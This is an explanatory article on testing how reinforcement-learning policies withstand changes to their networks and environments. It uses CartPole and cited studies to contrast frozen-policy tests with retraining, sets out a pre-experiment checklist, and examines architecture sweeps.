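# Testing how well reinforcement-learning policies withstand changes to their network and environment

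## How a policy is trained and which parts can change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called an agent gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a real machine, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network. Researchers mostly report how well a policy scores in the environment where it trained. A robustness test measures how much that score changes when someone alters the network or the environment.

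### The CartPole task

CartPole is simple enough to illustrate every part of this. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. In the standard version, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent receives four numbers at each time step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. An older version stops at 200 steps, so a score of 200 is the maximum in that version but less than half the maximum in the standard one.

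The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, a distribution $\rho_0$ of starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ and the dynamics $P$, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In CartPole, the dynamics are ordinary mechanics. Gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the force of the push determine how the cart and pole move.

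The state is everything that affects what happens next, and the observation is the part the agent receives. In CartPole the two are the same. If the two velocities are hidden, the observation no longer contains the full state, because a pole at 3 degrees may be falling or recovering and the angle alone does not show which. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) note in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that in such cases describing the state may require the whole history of observations and actions.

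The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a perfect 500-step episode with a reward of 1 per step has a discounted return of $(1-0.99^{500})/(1-0.99) \approx 99.34$. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports CartPole results on this discounted scale, so its 99.3 describes the same performance as an undiscounted 500 in another paper.

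Averaging the return over random starts, and over any randomness in the policy and the dynamics, gives the expected return:

$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 \sim \rho_0,\quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $T$ is the length of the episode. Papers on training often write only $J(\pi)$ because the dynamics never change, but work on robustness needs the second argument. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust training methods, writes out both the dynamics and the reward.

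### How the algorithms learn

Value-based methods learn the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The deep Q-network (DQN) takes CartPole's four numbers as input and outputs an estimated value for each of the two pushes. The policy chooses the push with the higher value, but during training the agent sometimes pushes at random to explore. After a step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action taken towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated value in the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) explains two techniques that make this process more stable. Experience replay trains the network on random batches of stored past steps, and a target network, a copy of the network that is updated only occasionally,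 is used to compute the targets.

Taking the highest estimate tends to overstate an action's value. Suppose both pushes are truly worth 60 and the network's estimates are 62 and 58. The errors average zero, but the maximum is 62, and the next update carries the excess into the preceding state's estimate. To reduce this bias, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Double DQN, which chooses the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. Some overestimation remains because the target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are correlated, as Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) argue in *Deep Double Q-learning*. On CartPole, Eshwar and colleagues found that value estimates from DQN and Double DQN often exceeded 99.34, the most any episode can yield, while the policy's actual return was lower than that. A tester therefore has to run episodes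 and count rewards rather than rely on the network's estimates.

A maximum is easy to compute over two pushes but hard to compute over every possible motor torque. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem by using two networks. The actor, which is the policy, outputs an action, and the critic estimates how good that action is. In the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm (DDPG) of Lillicrap and colleagues, the critic learns much as DQN does, and training then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. DDPG needs real-valued actions, so Eshwar and colleagues compared it with competing algorithms on Inverted Pendulum, a task similar to CartPole but with a continuous force.

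*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced the twin delayed version, TD3. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, updates the actor less often than the critics, and smooths value targets over similar actions. In soft actor-critic (SAC), the actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes an objective that adds to each reward a bonus for randomness (entropy), weighted by a temperature setting. This trains the actor to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as it can.

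Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than a learned value function predicted. (That value function is a critic, so PPO also counts as an actor-critic method.) Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, within limits. With the common setting of 0.2, if the old policy pushed left with probability 0.5 in some state and that action had a positive advantage, the objective offers no gain from raising the probability beyond 0.6 in that round of updates. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the average score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39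 with no limit. The second average was negative because of one task that went very badly.

PPO needs fresh data for nearly every update, whereas DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC reuse old steps. For a tester, the more useful difference is which networks still run after training. In DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, only the actor does, so corrupting the critic then doesn't change behaviour. DQN has no separate actor. Its value network is the policy, so an error there can change the chosen action, for example from a left push to a right push.

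### What is inside the network

A CartPole policy can have two hidden layers of eight units each. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each of the four inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The first layer's eight results feed the second layer, whose eight results feed two outputs, one for each direction the cart can be pushed. Counting biases, the network has 40 + 72 + 18 = 130 adjustable numbers, all loosely called its weights. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. With 64 units per layer the count rises to 4,610, and with 256 it rises to 67,586. Eshwar and colleagues tried this whole range on CartPole, from 8–8 to 256–256.

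Without activation functions, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. Tanh squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so an unusually large input passes through at full size, whereas tanh would compress it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) uses (64, 64, tanh) to mean two hidden layers of 64 tanh units.

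Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network. Lillicrap and colleagues used batch normalisation to handle inputs such as positions and velocities, which have different units and ranges. It gives each component the same mean and variance across a training batch. At test time, the network instead uses running averages of the mean and variance from training. Like the weights, these averages depend on the training environment, so they can be out of date once the environment changes. Layer normalisation avoids stored averages by rescaling across the units of a layer for one input at a time.

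All the networks described so far choose an action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network carries a set of internal numbers from one step to the next, so its output can depend on the past. A recurrent policy could in principle balance the pole without observing the velocities, by comparing successive angles. The most common type of recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared a plain network of two 64-unit tanh layers with one that has a 256-unit LSTM on top of two 256-unit layers. Because the second network is also larger, a difference in results cannot be attributed to memory alone.

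### Why another seed gives another policy

The initial weights, CartPole's starting positions and the exploratory pushes used in training are all random. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper on removing such variation, describes another source of randomness in DQN, the random choice of stored steps for each update. The training seed fixes all these draws, provided the software is otherwise deterministic. Changing the seed leads to differences that compound, because the early policy determines which states the agent visits, and those states become the training data that shape the next policy.

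Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that a significance test gave p = 0.0016. Five seeds per group can therefore produce a convincing difference by chance alone. The experiment gives little indication of how often this happens, because ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways and it shows only one.

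The spread in returns across seeds depends on the algorithm and the network. On CartPole, Eshwar and colleagues ran ten seeds per configuration. DQN with 8–8 layers ended at an average discounted return of 42.4 with a standard deviation of 27.1, while PPO with 64–64 layers ended at 99.3 with practically no deviation. Haarnoja and colleagues also report that SAC performs similarly across seeds. But two policies with equal returns, such as two that both balance the pole for 500 steps, can have different weights and behave differently, and they may perform differently once the pole gets heavier.

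### Where a perturbation can enter

In each step of CartPole, the state produces an observation, the network turns it into an action, the action reaches the cart, and the dynamics then produce the next state. A tester can intervene at any of these points or change the network itself. In the table, a tilde marks a disturbed signal.

| Entry point | In symbols | Example on CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, before training | the form of $\pi$ | hidden layers of 8 units instead of 64 |
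| Weights, after training | $\theta$ becomes $\theta + \Delta$ | small random errors on all 130 weights |
| Dynamics | $P_0$ becomes $P$ | a pole twice as heavy |
| Observation | $\tilde o_t$ replaces $s_t$ | an angle sensor that reads one degree high |
| Action | $\tilde a_t$ replaces $a_t$ | one push in ten goes in a random direction |
| Timing | $\tilde a_t = a_{t-\delta}$ | each push arrives two steps late |

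A new architecture needs new training, so the change in the first row always requires a retraining test. Altered weights are tested on a frozen policy, which has stopped learning. The changes in the other four rows can be tested either way.

Published schemes mostly cover the lower part of the table. Chen and colleagues list six sources of change, all outside the network: dynamics, observation, action, reward, latency, and what they call semantics, such as how a scene looks or where a goal is. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), an earlier benchmark, has four headings (observed state, observed reward, action, environment). *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated hands, has two headings, signals and the physical environment, and includes the hands' starting pose in the second. The counterpart of that pose in CartPole is the range of starting values, which a user can widen with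 one option when resetting the environment. Corrupting reward during training can change the policy itself, but the table omits reward because corrupting it during a frozen-policy test changes only the score, unless the policy takes reward as an input.

The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2020) reports CartPole tests with random actions and, separately, with changed push force, gravity and pole length. Packer and colleagues also treat push force as a property of the environment. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, however, a motor that delivers half the commanded force could count as an action shift, because that category includes calibration error. The cart moves the same way in either case. A test report should therefore give the quantity changed and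 the size of the change, because the category name specifies neither.

### What nominal return leaves out

The score in the unmodified environment, $J(\pi, P_0)$, does not determine the score $J(\pi, P)$ for any other $P$. In CartPole, for example, each step earns 1 whether the pole stands upright or leans at 11 degrees, so a policy that holds the pole nearly still and one that swings it close to the limit both score 500. A slightly stronger push could end the second policy's episode but not the first's.

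Packer and colleagues counted a CartPole episode as a success if the pole stayed up for at least 195 of 200 steps. With default physics, three combinations succeeded in 100% of episodes in all five runs: PPO with the plain network, and A2C (an actor-critic algorithm) with the plain and with the recurrent network. When push force, pole length and pole mass were varied beyond the values used in training, success fell to 86.2% for PPO, 93.6% for plain A2C and 83.0% for recurrent A2C, with standard deviations of 9 to 13 points, too large to rank the three. The percentages also combine policies trained only on the defaults with policies trained on a moderate range and tested on a wider one, so they do not isolate what a default-trained policy loses. Still, the losses varied widely from run to run, even though every run had scored 100% with default physics. On HalfCheetah, PPO with the plain network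 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes with default physics, nearly as many as on CartPole, but in 38.5% under the corresponding changes.

The same policy can withstand some changes much better than others. Chen and colleagues tested a network that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, on the task of inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest changes they measured, the network kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur.

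## Deciding what to change and what to hold fixed

Suppose researchers report that PPO on CartPole is robust to a pole twice as heavy. They may have trained a policy with the standard pole, frozen it, and run it with the heavy one. Or they may have trained a new policy with the heavy pole and found that it learned to balance it. The first experiment tests a particular policy, while the second tests PPO, the algorithm used to train it. The two results can easily disagree, because PPO may be able to learn to balance the heavy pole even if the frozen policy drops it at once.

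### Four designs

Researchers use the term "robustness test" for at least four designs. These designs differ in whether learning stops before the change and, if learning continues, whether researchers retune the hyperparameters.

| Design | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy in a changed environment | These trained policies keep working under the changes tested, with no further learning | Whether they withstand other changes, and how well the algorithm would learn in the changed environment |
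| Frozen policy with an altered network | The learned behaviour survives this alteration, such as rounding the weights | Whether it survives changes in the environment, and whether a network of the altered form could have learned the task |
| Retraining with old hyperparameters | The training recipe works under the new conditions without adjustment | Whether a policy trained earlier would survive the change |
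| Retraining with new tuning | The algorithm can reach this score under the new conditions, given this much tuning | Whether it would do so untuned, and whether a policy trained earlier would survive |

Chen and colleagues train each algorithm on the nominal task with its own procedure and budget, freeze the resulting policies, and test them all on the same grid of environment changes. They use five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. Algorithms built for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

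A frozen policy's test results also need to be read against the conditions it was trained on. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested frozen policies trained at five levels of domain randomisation, from default physics only to a very wide range. One fixed set of test environments lay outside the training range for policies trained on default physics, partly inside it at the middle level, and wholly inside it at the two widest levels. Good performance on that set shows that a default-trained policy copes with unfamiliar dynamics, but for a policy from the widest level it shows only that the policy handles dynamics of a kind it could have met in training.

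Altering a frozen policy's network leaves everything outside the agent unchanged. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the policy that training optimises from the implementation that runs it. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, removing some of them or moving the policy to other hardware can change the chosen action after training. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested such a change.

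If a policy is retrained after a change, interpreting its score requires considering the hyperparameters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) compared four algorithms on six small tasks, once with the best settings for each task and once with a single setting for all six. A deep Q-learning agent looked reliable with the best settings for each task, but with the single setting it did worse than random actions on two tasks. So a low score after retraining with old hyperparameters may mean only that the learning rate or batch size no longer suits the task. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) documents this problem across Atari games.

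Retuning removes that ambiguity, but the score then depends on how much tuning was done, so comparing algorithms this way requires equal tuning effort for each. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that tuning can change how algorithms rank. After tuning, one algorithm outperformed another over 49 datasets of stored experience, although it had lost to that algorithm under the published settings.

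Published comparisons sometimes mix tests of a fixed policy with tests of a policy trained under the change. *Robust Gymnasium* reports PPO results on HalfCheetah with noise of standard deviation 0.10 added to different signals. The return was 5,751 with no noise, 901 with noisy observations, 3,790 with noisy actions and 6,812 with noisy rewards. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, the observation and action results come from a frozen policy, whereas the reward result comes from a different policy, which trained with noisy rewards and then ran without noise. The higher return with noisy rewards therefore doesn't measure how noise affects a fixed policy.

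A tester can also let the agent keep learning after the change, which measures adaptation. In a grid-world experiment, Wibowo and colleagues changed one component after episode 250 of 400 while training continued. When they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction, DQN's success rate averaged 95.8% before the change and 44.0% after it, and ended at 61.2%. The 44.0% combines the initial damage with the relearning, so it is a poor measure of how a frozen policy would perform. They measured immediate impact separately, as the difference between the last value before the change and the first value after it, and found only −1.6 percentage points. However, each value is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single new episode can lower it by at most 2 points. Stopping learning at the change and running a full batch of episodes would measure the immediate damage better.

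### The Reliable Policy Iteration study

The CartPole comparison by Eshwar and colleagues is a good case for working out which design a study used and what follows from that design. It tests a training method called Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI) for what the paper's title calls "performance robustness across architecture and environment perturbations".

RPI modifies policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of every action under the current policy and switching to the policy that picks the highest-valued action in each state. If the values are exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one. A neural network only approximates the values, and its errors can make the new policy worse. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the estimation step. The new estimate must be at least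 as high as the previous one everywhere, but no higher than the immediate reward plus that same estimate's discounted value for what follows. Among the estimates that meet both conditions, RPI picks the one farthest from the previous estimate.

When the dynamics are known and the starting estimate meets the forecast condition, the authors prove that the estimates never decrease and never exceed the true value of the current policy. (The robustness paper prints this last inequality the wrong way round in one place.) The practical version doesn't know the dynamics, so it replaces the conditions with penalties. For a stored step with target $y$, computed much as in DQN, the network's estimate $f$ incurs the loss

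$$-c\,f + \lambda_1 \max(f-y,\,0) + \lambda_2 \max(q_{\min}-f,\,0)$$

where $c$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive settings and $q_{\min}$ is a fixed floor. The first term pushes the estimate up. The second pushes it back down once it passes the target, provided $\lambda_1$ is larger than $c$. The usual squared error, by contrast, treats an estimate 2 above the target just like one 2 below. Putting the new loss into DQN gives the version for CartPole, and putting it into DDPG gives the version for Inverted Pendulum. The proof doesn't cover either version, although in the experiments their estimates did stay below the measured returns.

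The study has two experiments. In the first, the authors trained each algorithm with six sizes of two-layer network, from 8–8 to 256–256 on CartPole and from 32–32 to 512–512 on Inverted Pendulum. In the second, they halved or doubled gravity, cart mass or pole mass, one at a time, giving six variants of each task. With four algorithms per task and 10 seeds per configuration, the two experiments total 960 training runs, all on one laptop.

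The table gives the average discounted return over the last tenth of training for the smallest and largest networks. The maximum is about 99.3 on CartPole and 100 on Inverted Pendulum.

| Algorithm | CartPole, 8–8 | CartPole, 256–256 | Inverted Pendulum, 32–32 | Inverted Pendulum, 512–512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 21.6 | 70.8 | – | – |
| DQN | 42.4 | 75.0 | – | – |
| DDPG | – | – | 99.8 | 99.8 |
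| TD3 | – | – | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 89.8 | 99.3 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| RPI | 85.4 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

On CartPole, Double DQN lost more than two thirds of its return with the smallest network (8–8) and DQN lost more than two fifths, while PPO lost only 10% and RPI 14%. This is good evidence that RPI tolerates a small network better than DQN and Double DQN, the two methods it most resembles. PPO's average return on this network was 4.4 points higher than RPI's, but the standard deviations across seeds were 12 to 14 points, so these results don't show that either is better.

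According to the abstract, RPI also reaches near-optimal performance early. On CartPole with 8–8 layers, however, RPI was the slowest of the four algorithms, taking an average of 66,100 steps to first solve the task, while PPO took 41,300. With 256–256 layers, RPI was the fastest, at 14,700 steps.

PPO did better with the larger network on CartPole but much worse with it on Inverted Pendulum, while TD3 stayed at about 100 with every size. Since the effect of network size on PPO didn't carry over between two tasks this similar, there is little reason to expect any of the study's conclusions to carry over to a walking robot.

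#### What the study tested

Every variant in both experiments began with an untrained network. This was unavoidable when changing the network size, but for the physical changes, the researchers could have taken policies trained under standard gravity and run them under doubled gravity. Instead, they trained new policies under doubled gravity, using hyperparameters tuned on the standard task. The study therefore tests retraining with old hyperparameters. It supports the claim that someone with a somewhat different cart and pole can use the same RPI settings and expect similar learning. It does not test how well a policy already running on a machine would perform with a heavier pole, although this would have required only extra episodes with the policies already trained.

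The algorithms also differed little in how they responded to the physical changes. The paper reports that all the methods were fairly stable under these changes, and RPI already led DQN and Double DQN with standard physics. The algorithms may all be robust to such changes, but it seems at least as likely that halving or doubling one parameter barely alters how hard the task is to learn. In that case, the experiment could hardly have exposed a fragile algorithm.

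Two details of the set-up weaken particular comparisons. On Inverted Pendulum, PPO was trained with a discount factor of 0.999, the value used to tune its hyperparameters, but its policies were scored at 0.99 like every other algorithm's. A policy that never drops the pole gets the maximum score under either discount, but PPO was learning a differently weighted objective from its competitors, which may partly explain its low scores. The mismatch was the same at every network size, so it can't by itself explain PPO's decline from 85.5 to 59.0. On CartPole, Double DQN ran with settings adapted from DQN's, which may partly explain its especially poor result at 8–8.

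### Why a frozen policy needs a retrained reference

If a frozen policy's return falls when a tester runs it in a changed environment, the policy may be brittle, meaning that it relies on details of its training environment, or the changed environment may be harder for any policy. The tester can't distinguish these explanations using only the nominal score, because it comes from the original environment. The tester also needs the score of a policy trained in the changed environment.

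Write $\pi_0$ for the policy trained under the nominal dynamics $P_0$, and $\pi_P$ for a policy that the same algorithm trains under the changed dynamics $P$. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J(\pi_0,P_0)-J(\pi_0,P)}_{\text{total drop}} \;=\; \underbrace{J(\pi_0,P_0)-J(\pi_P,P)}_{\text{harder task}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi_P,P)-J(\pi_0,P)}_{\text{brittle policy}}$$

Each $J$ should be an average over several training seeds, and a success rate can take the place of the return.

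#### The Go1 robot

Much of a drop in success can come from the task itself becoming harder. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had a language model write the observation and reward functions for several tasks and used PPO to train policies on them. In one task, a simulated four-legged Go1 robot takes a random sideways push of 150 to 400 newtons every 75 steps. The robot succeeds if it stays up for 500 steps while its body moves less than 10 centimetres on average. With the best functions found, policies succeeded in 50.3% of episodes. When they doubled the force and trained new policies under the stronger pushes, the success rate was 17.8%. When they made the pushes more frequent instead, retrained policies succeeded in 10.3% of episodes.

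The study has no frozen-policy results. Suppose the original policies, run without retraining, had succeeded in 15% of episodes under doubled force, compared with 50.3% under nominal force. Only 2.8 points of that 35.3-point loss would be due to the policies having trained with weaker pushes, because policies retrained with doubled force reach only 17.8%. The other 32.5 points would remain after retraining, so the full loss would make the original policies look more brittle than they are. Training for robustness would address only the 2.8 points.

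That split depends on how well the reference policies were retrained. They had the same 25 million training steps as the originals, and a harder task may need more. They also kept the PPO settings from the nominal task, as well as observation and reward functions that the search had selected for success under ordinary pushes. The robot may therefore be capable of more than the 17.8% they achieved. If longer training raised the reference to 40%, the same hypothetical drop of 35.3 points would split into 10.3 for the harder task and 25.0 for the brittle policy, making brittleness the main cause. A tester should train the reference until its learning curve flattens. If a frozen policy beats the retrained one, that is a clear sign that the reference has had too little training or has unsuitable settings.

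How much of the performance drop comes from the task being harder also depends on the change. Jaswal and colleagues ran a similar test on a robot arm that follows a moving target. The success rate of retrained policies fell from 53.9% to 45.1% when the target moved faster, and to 29.9% when it followed a larger path. Each change therefore needs its own retrained reference, even on the same robot.

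#### Other references

*Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020) presents the comparison as a square table. It covers PPO policies trained in different wind conditions on Ant-wind, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot moves through wind, with each policy also run in all the other conditions. Each column shows brittleness because it holds the environment constant and compares the policy trained there with policies trained elsewhere. A row follows one policy across environments, so it mixes the policy's brittleness with differences in how difficult the environments are. On this task, policies trained in one environment did not transfer well to the others.

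When retraining is impractical or learning itself is the weak point, a planner that knows the changed dynamics can serve as the reference. In Pan (2026), *TAPE*, the environment is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one cell per step, after which a hidden rule updates the whole row, and the goal is to turn every cell to 0. Under rules absent from training, the best learned agents succeeded in 5.6% of episodes. Even a planner that was given the true rule, and chose at each step among 512 random action sequences, succeeded in only 18.7%. The learned agents therefore reached about 30% of the planner's success rate.

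The planner's score isn't an upper limit, because it looks only eight steps ahead. Another agent, which kept a running estimate of which rule was in force, succeeded in 20.2% of episodes. Pan also checked whether the goal was reachable in a smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps, and found it solvable under every rule. The best learned agents had succeeded in 8.2% of episodes under the training rules, so their success rate fell by 2.6 percentage points under the new ones. Some of that drop may be due to the new rules being harder rather than unfamiliar, since 22 of the 30 were chaotic. Running the planner separately on the training rules and the new rules would show how much harder the new ones are.

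Many benchmarks have no reference of this kind. Chen and colleagues scale scores so that 0 and 100 correspond to two fixed returns for each task, and they use the same two returns under every change. This makes tasks with different reward scales comparable and allows a fair ranking of policies under any one change. But if a policy's score drops from 80 to 40 under altered gravity, the policy may be brittle, the task may have become harder, or both.

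### A checklist to fill in before the first run

Most problems in these studies are hard to fix afterwards but easy to avoid with a plan written before the experiment. The plan needs only five entries: the claim, what will vary, what will stay fixed, the reference for comparison and the pass criterion.

The claim should name either a policy or an algorithm, because that choice determines whether the test uses frozen policies or retraining. An accurate claim for the physical changes in the RPI study would be "with settings tuned on the standard task, RPI still learns well when one physical parameter is halved or doubled". The claim should cover only the listed changes. Wibowo and colleagues likewise recommend limiting robustness claims to the components and changes tested.

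Chen and colleagues have a useful format for specifying each perturbation: where it enters, which quantity it alters, how it is constructed, its size, how often its value is redrawn, any schedule over time, and the random seed. How often the value is redrawn is easy to forget, but a sensor error that stays constant for a whole episode is a different test from one that changes at every step.

The nominal score should come from fresh runs. Jaswal and colleagues picked their Go1 functions as the best of 30 candidates, with a success rate of 55% over three seeds. When they retrained with those functions over ten new seeds, the rate was 48%. Anyone who used 55% as the nominal score would have attributed a seven-point drop to the perturbation when it came from lucky selection.

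The pass criterion needs a threshold and a condition for calling the test inconclusive, for example when the retrained policies also fail. The numbers in the CartPole example below are illustrative, and a real application would need its own.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that the test could prove wrong, about a policy or about an algorithm | PPO policies trained with the standard pole still balance a pole twice as heavy, with no further learning |
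| Thing varied | Where the change enters, the quantity, its size, and how long each value lasts | Dynamics: pole mass, doubled, constant in every episode |
| Things fixed | Weights or training recipe, training conditions, and everything else that affects the score | All weights of ten 64–64 networks; always taking the more probable push; all other physics; the range of starting positions; the 500-step limit |
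| Reference | The nominal score, and a score obtained in the changed environment | The same ten policies with the standard pole; ten new policies trained with the heavy pole until their returns level off |
| Pass criterion | A threshold, and what would make the test inconclusive | Frozen policies average at least 90% of the retrained policies' return; inconclusive if the retrained policies average below 450 steps |

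## Retraining with a different network

An architecture sweep trains new policies with a range of networks, so it tests the training algorithm. People run these sweeps to learn whether the algorithm still works with a different network and whether they can keep the rest of the training setup. They may need a smaller network for a cheap processor or a larger one for a harder task.

### Choosing the networks to compare

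A sweep can vary the number of layers, their width, the activation function, the normalisation and whether the network has memory. The sizes tested should include the published default as well as much smaller and much larger ones, because performance can change abruptly with size. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach commanded goals, using networks of 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks and up to 1,024 layers on one of the hardest. Performance often stayed low and then jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. In the second maze, ending the sweep at 32 layers would have made depth look almost irrelevant.

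In actor-critic algorithms, a tester should change the actor and the critic both separately and together. When Wang and colleagues varied the depth of both networks, a deeper critic helped more on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, while a deeper actor helped more in a maze for a four-legged robot. With a humanoid robot, both networks had to be deeper to get the full gain, so a tester who deepened only one would have missed much of it.

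Changing a network's shape usually also changes its number of weights. On CartPole, two layers of 64 units have 4,610 weights. Adding a third layer of 64 units raises the count to 8,770, so any improvement could come from the extra layer or from the extra weights. Three layers of 46 units have 4,648 weights, so comparing them with the original two layers is a fairer test of depth. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. (Wang and colleagues reverse this rule in one sentence.) On three tasks, they found that 8 layers of 256 units did better than 4 layers of 2,048 units. The wide network had more than 20 times as many weights, so the deeper network's advantage can't have come from having more weights.

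Networks with the same number of weights can differ in computing time, because layers run one after another. On the humanoid task, training took 1.5 hours with 4 layers and 11 hours with 64. Networks with the same stated width can also differ in their number of weights. The network in Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026), *RN-D*, consists of blocks that widen the signal fourfold and then narrow it again. A block of width 256 therefore has about 524,000 weights, eight times as many as a plain layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs. A tester has to choose whether to match weights, computation or training time, and report the other two.

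To test whether memory helps, the sweep should compare the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one that has as many weights, a control that the comparison by Packer and colleagues lacked. A policy that observes all four CartPole numbers has nothing useful to remember, so the sweep should also include a version with the velocities hidden. Information about the past can also reduce performance. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) gave their actor and critic the previous state, the previous action or both as additional inputs, and performance fell in all three cases.

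### A large network that broke PPO

An early sweep by Henderson and colleagues still shows what can go wrong when a policy is retrained with a different network. They changed either the policy network or the value network, left everything else at its default, and trained each version with five random seeds. The table gives PPO's average return over the last 100 episodes, after 2 million steps, with standard errors. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

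| Network changed | Task | 64–64 | 100–50–25 | 400–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Hopper | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,592 ± 196 | 61 ± 33 |
| Policy | HalfCheetah | 2,201 ± 323 | 1,314 ± 340 | −1,180 ± 444 |
| Value | Hopper | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,969 ± 111 | 2,704 ± 37 |
| Value | HalfCheetah | 2,201 ± 323 | 1,807 ± 309 | 1,523 ± 297 |

PPO's return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 with a 400–300 policy network but barely changed with a value network of the same size. That drop is about 39 times its standard error, so five seeds are ample to establish it. On HalfCheetah, PPO's return fell from 2,201 to 1,523 with the 400–300 value network, but this drop is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could be chance.

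The pattern did not hold for other algorithms. On Hopper, the return of ACKTR, another actor-critic method, fell from 1,930 to 152 with a large value network, while a large policy network, if anything, helped it (from 1,608 to 2,577). The effect of the activation function also depended on which network it was used in. For PPO on HalfCheetah, replacing tanh with ReLU in the policy network raised the return from 2,201 to 2,971, but the same replacement in the value network lowered it to 1,288.

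#### How far each update moved the policy

To explain PPO's collapse, Henderson and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy before and after an update. In a state $s$ with a finite set of actions, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}$$

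The divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart. If a CartPole policy pushes left with probability 0.5 in some state and an update raises this to 0.6, the divergence is 0.020. With the 400–300 policy network, PPO's updates had on average 33.5 times the divergence of updates with the 64–64 network. In the CartPole example, a divergence 33.5 times as large would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.93 in a single update. For Hopper, whose actions are continuous, the same ratio would mean that the average action shifts about 5.8 times as far, if the spread of actions stays the same.

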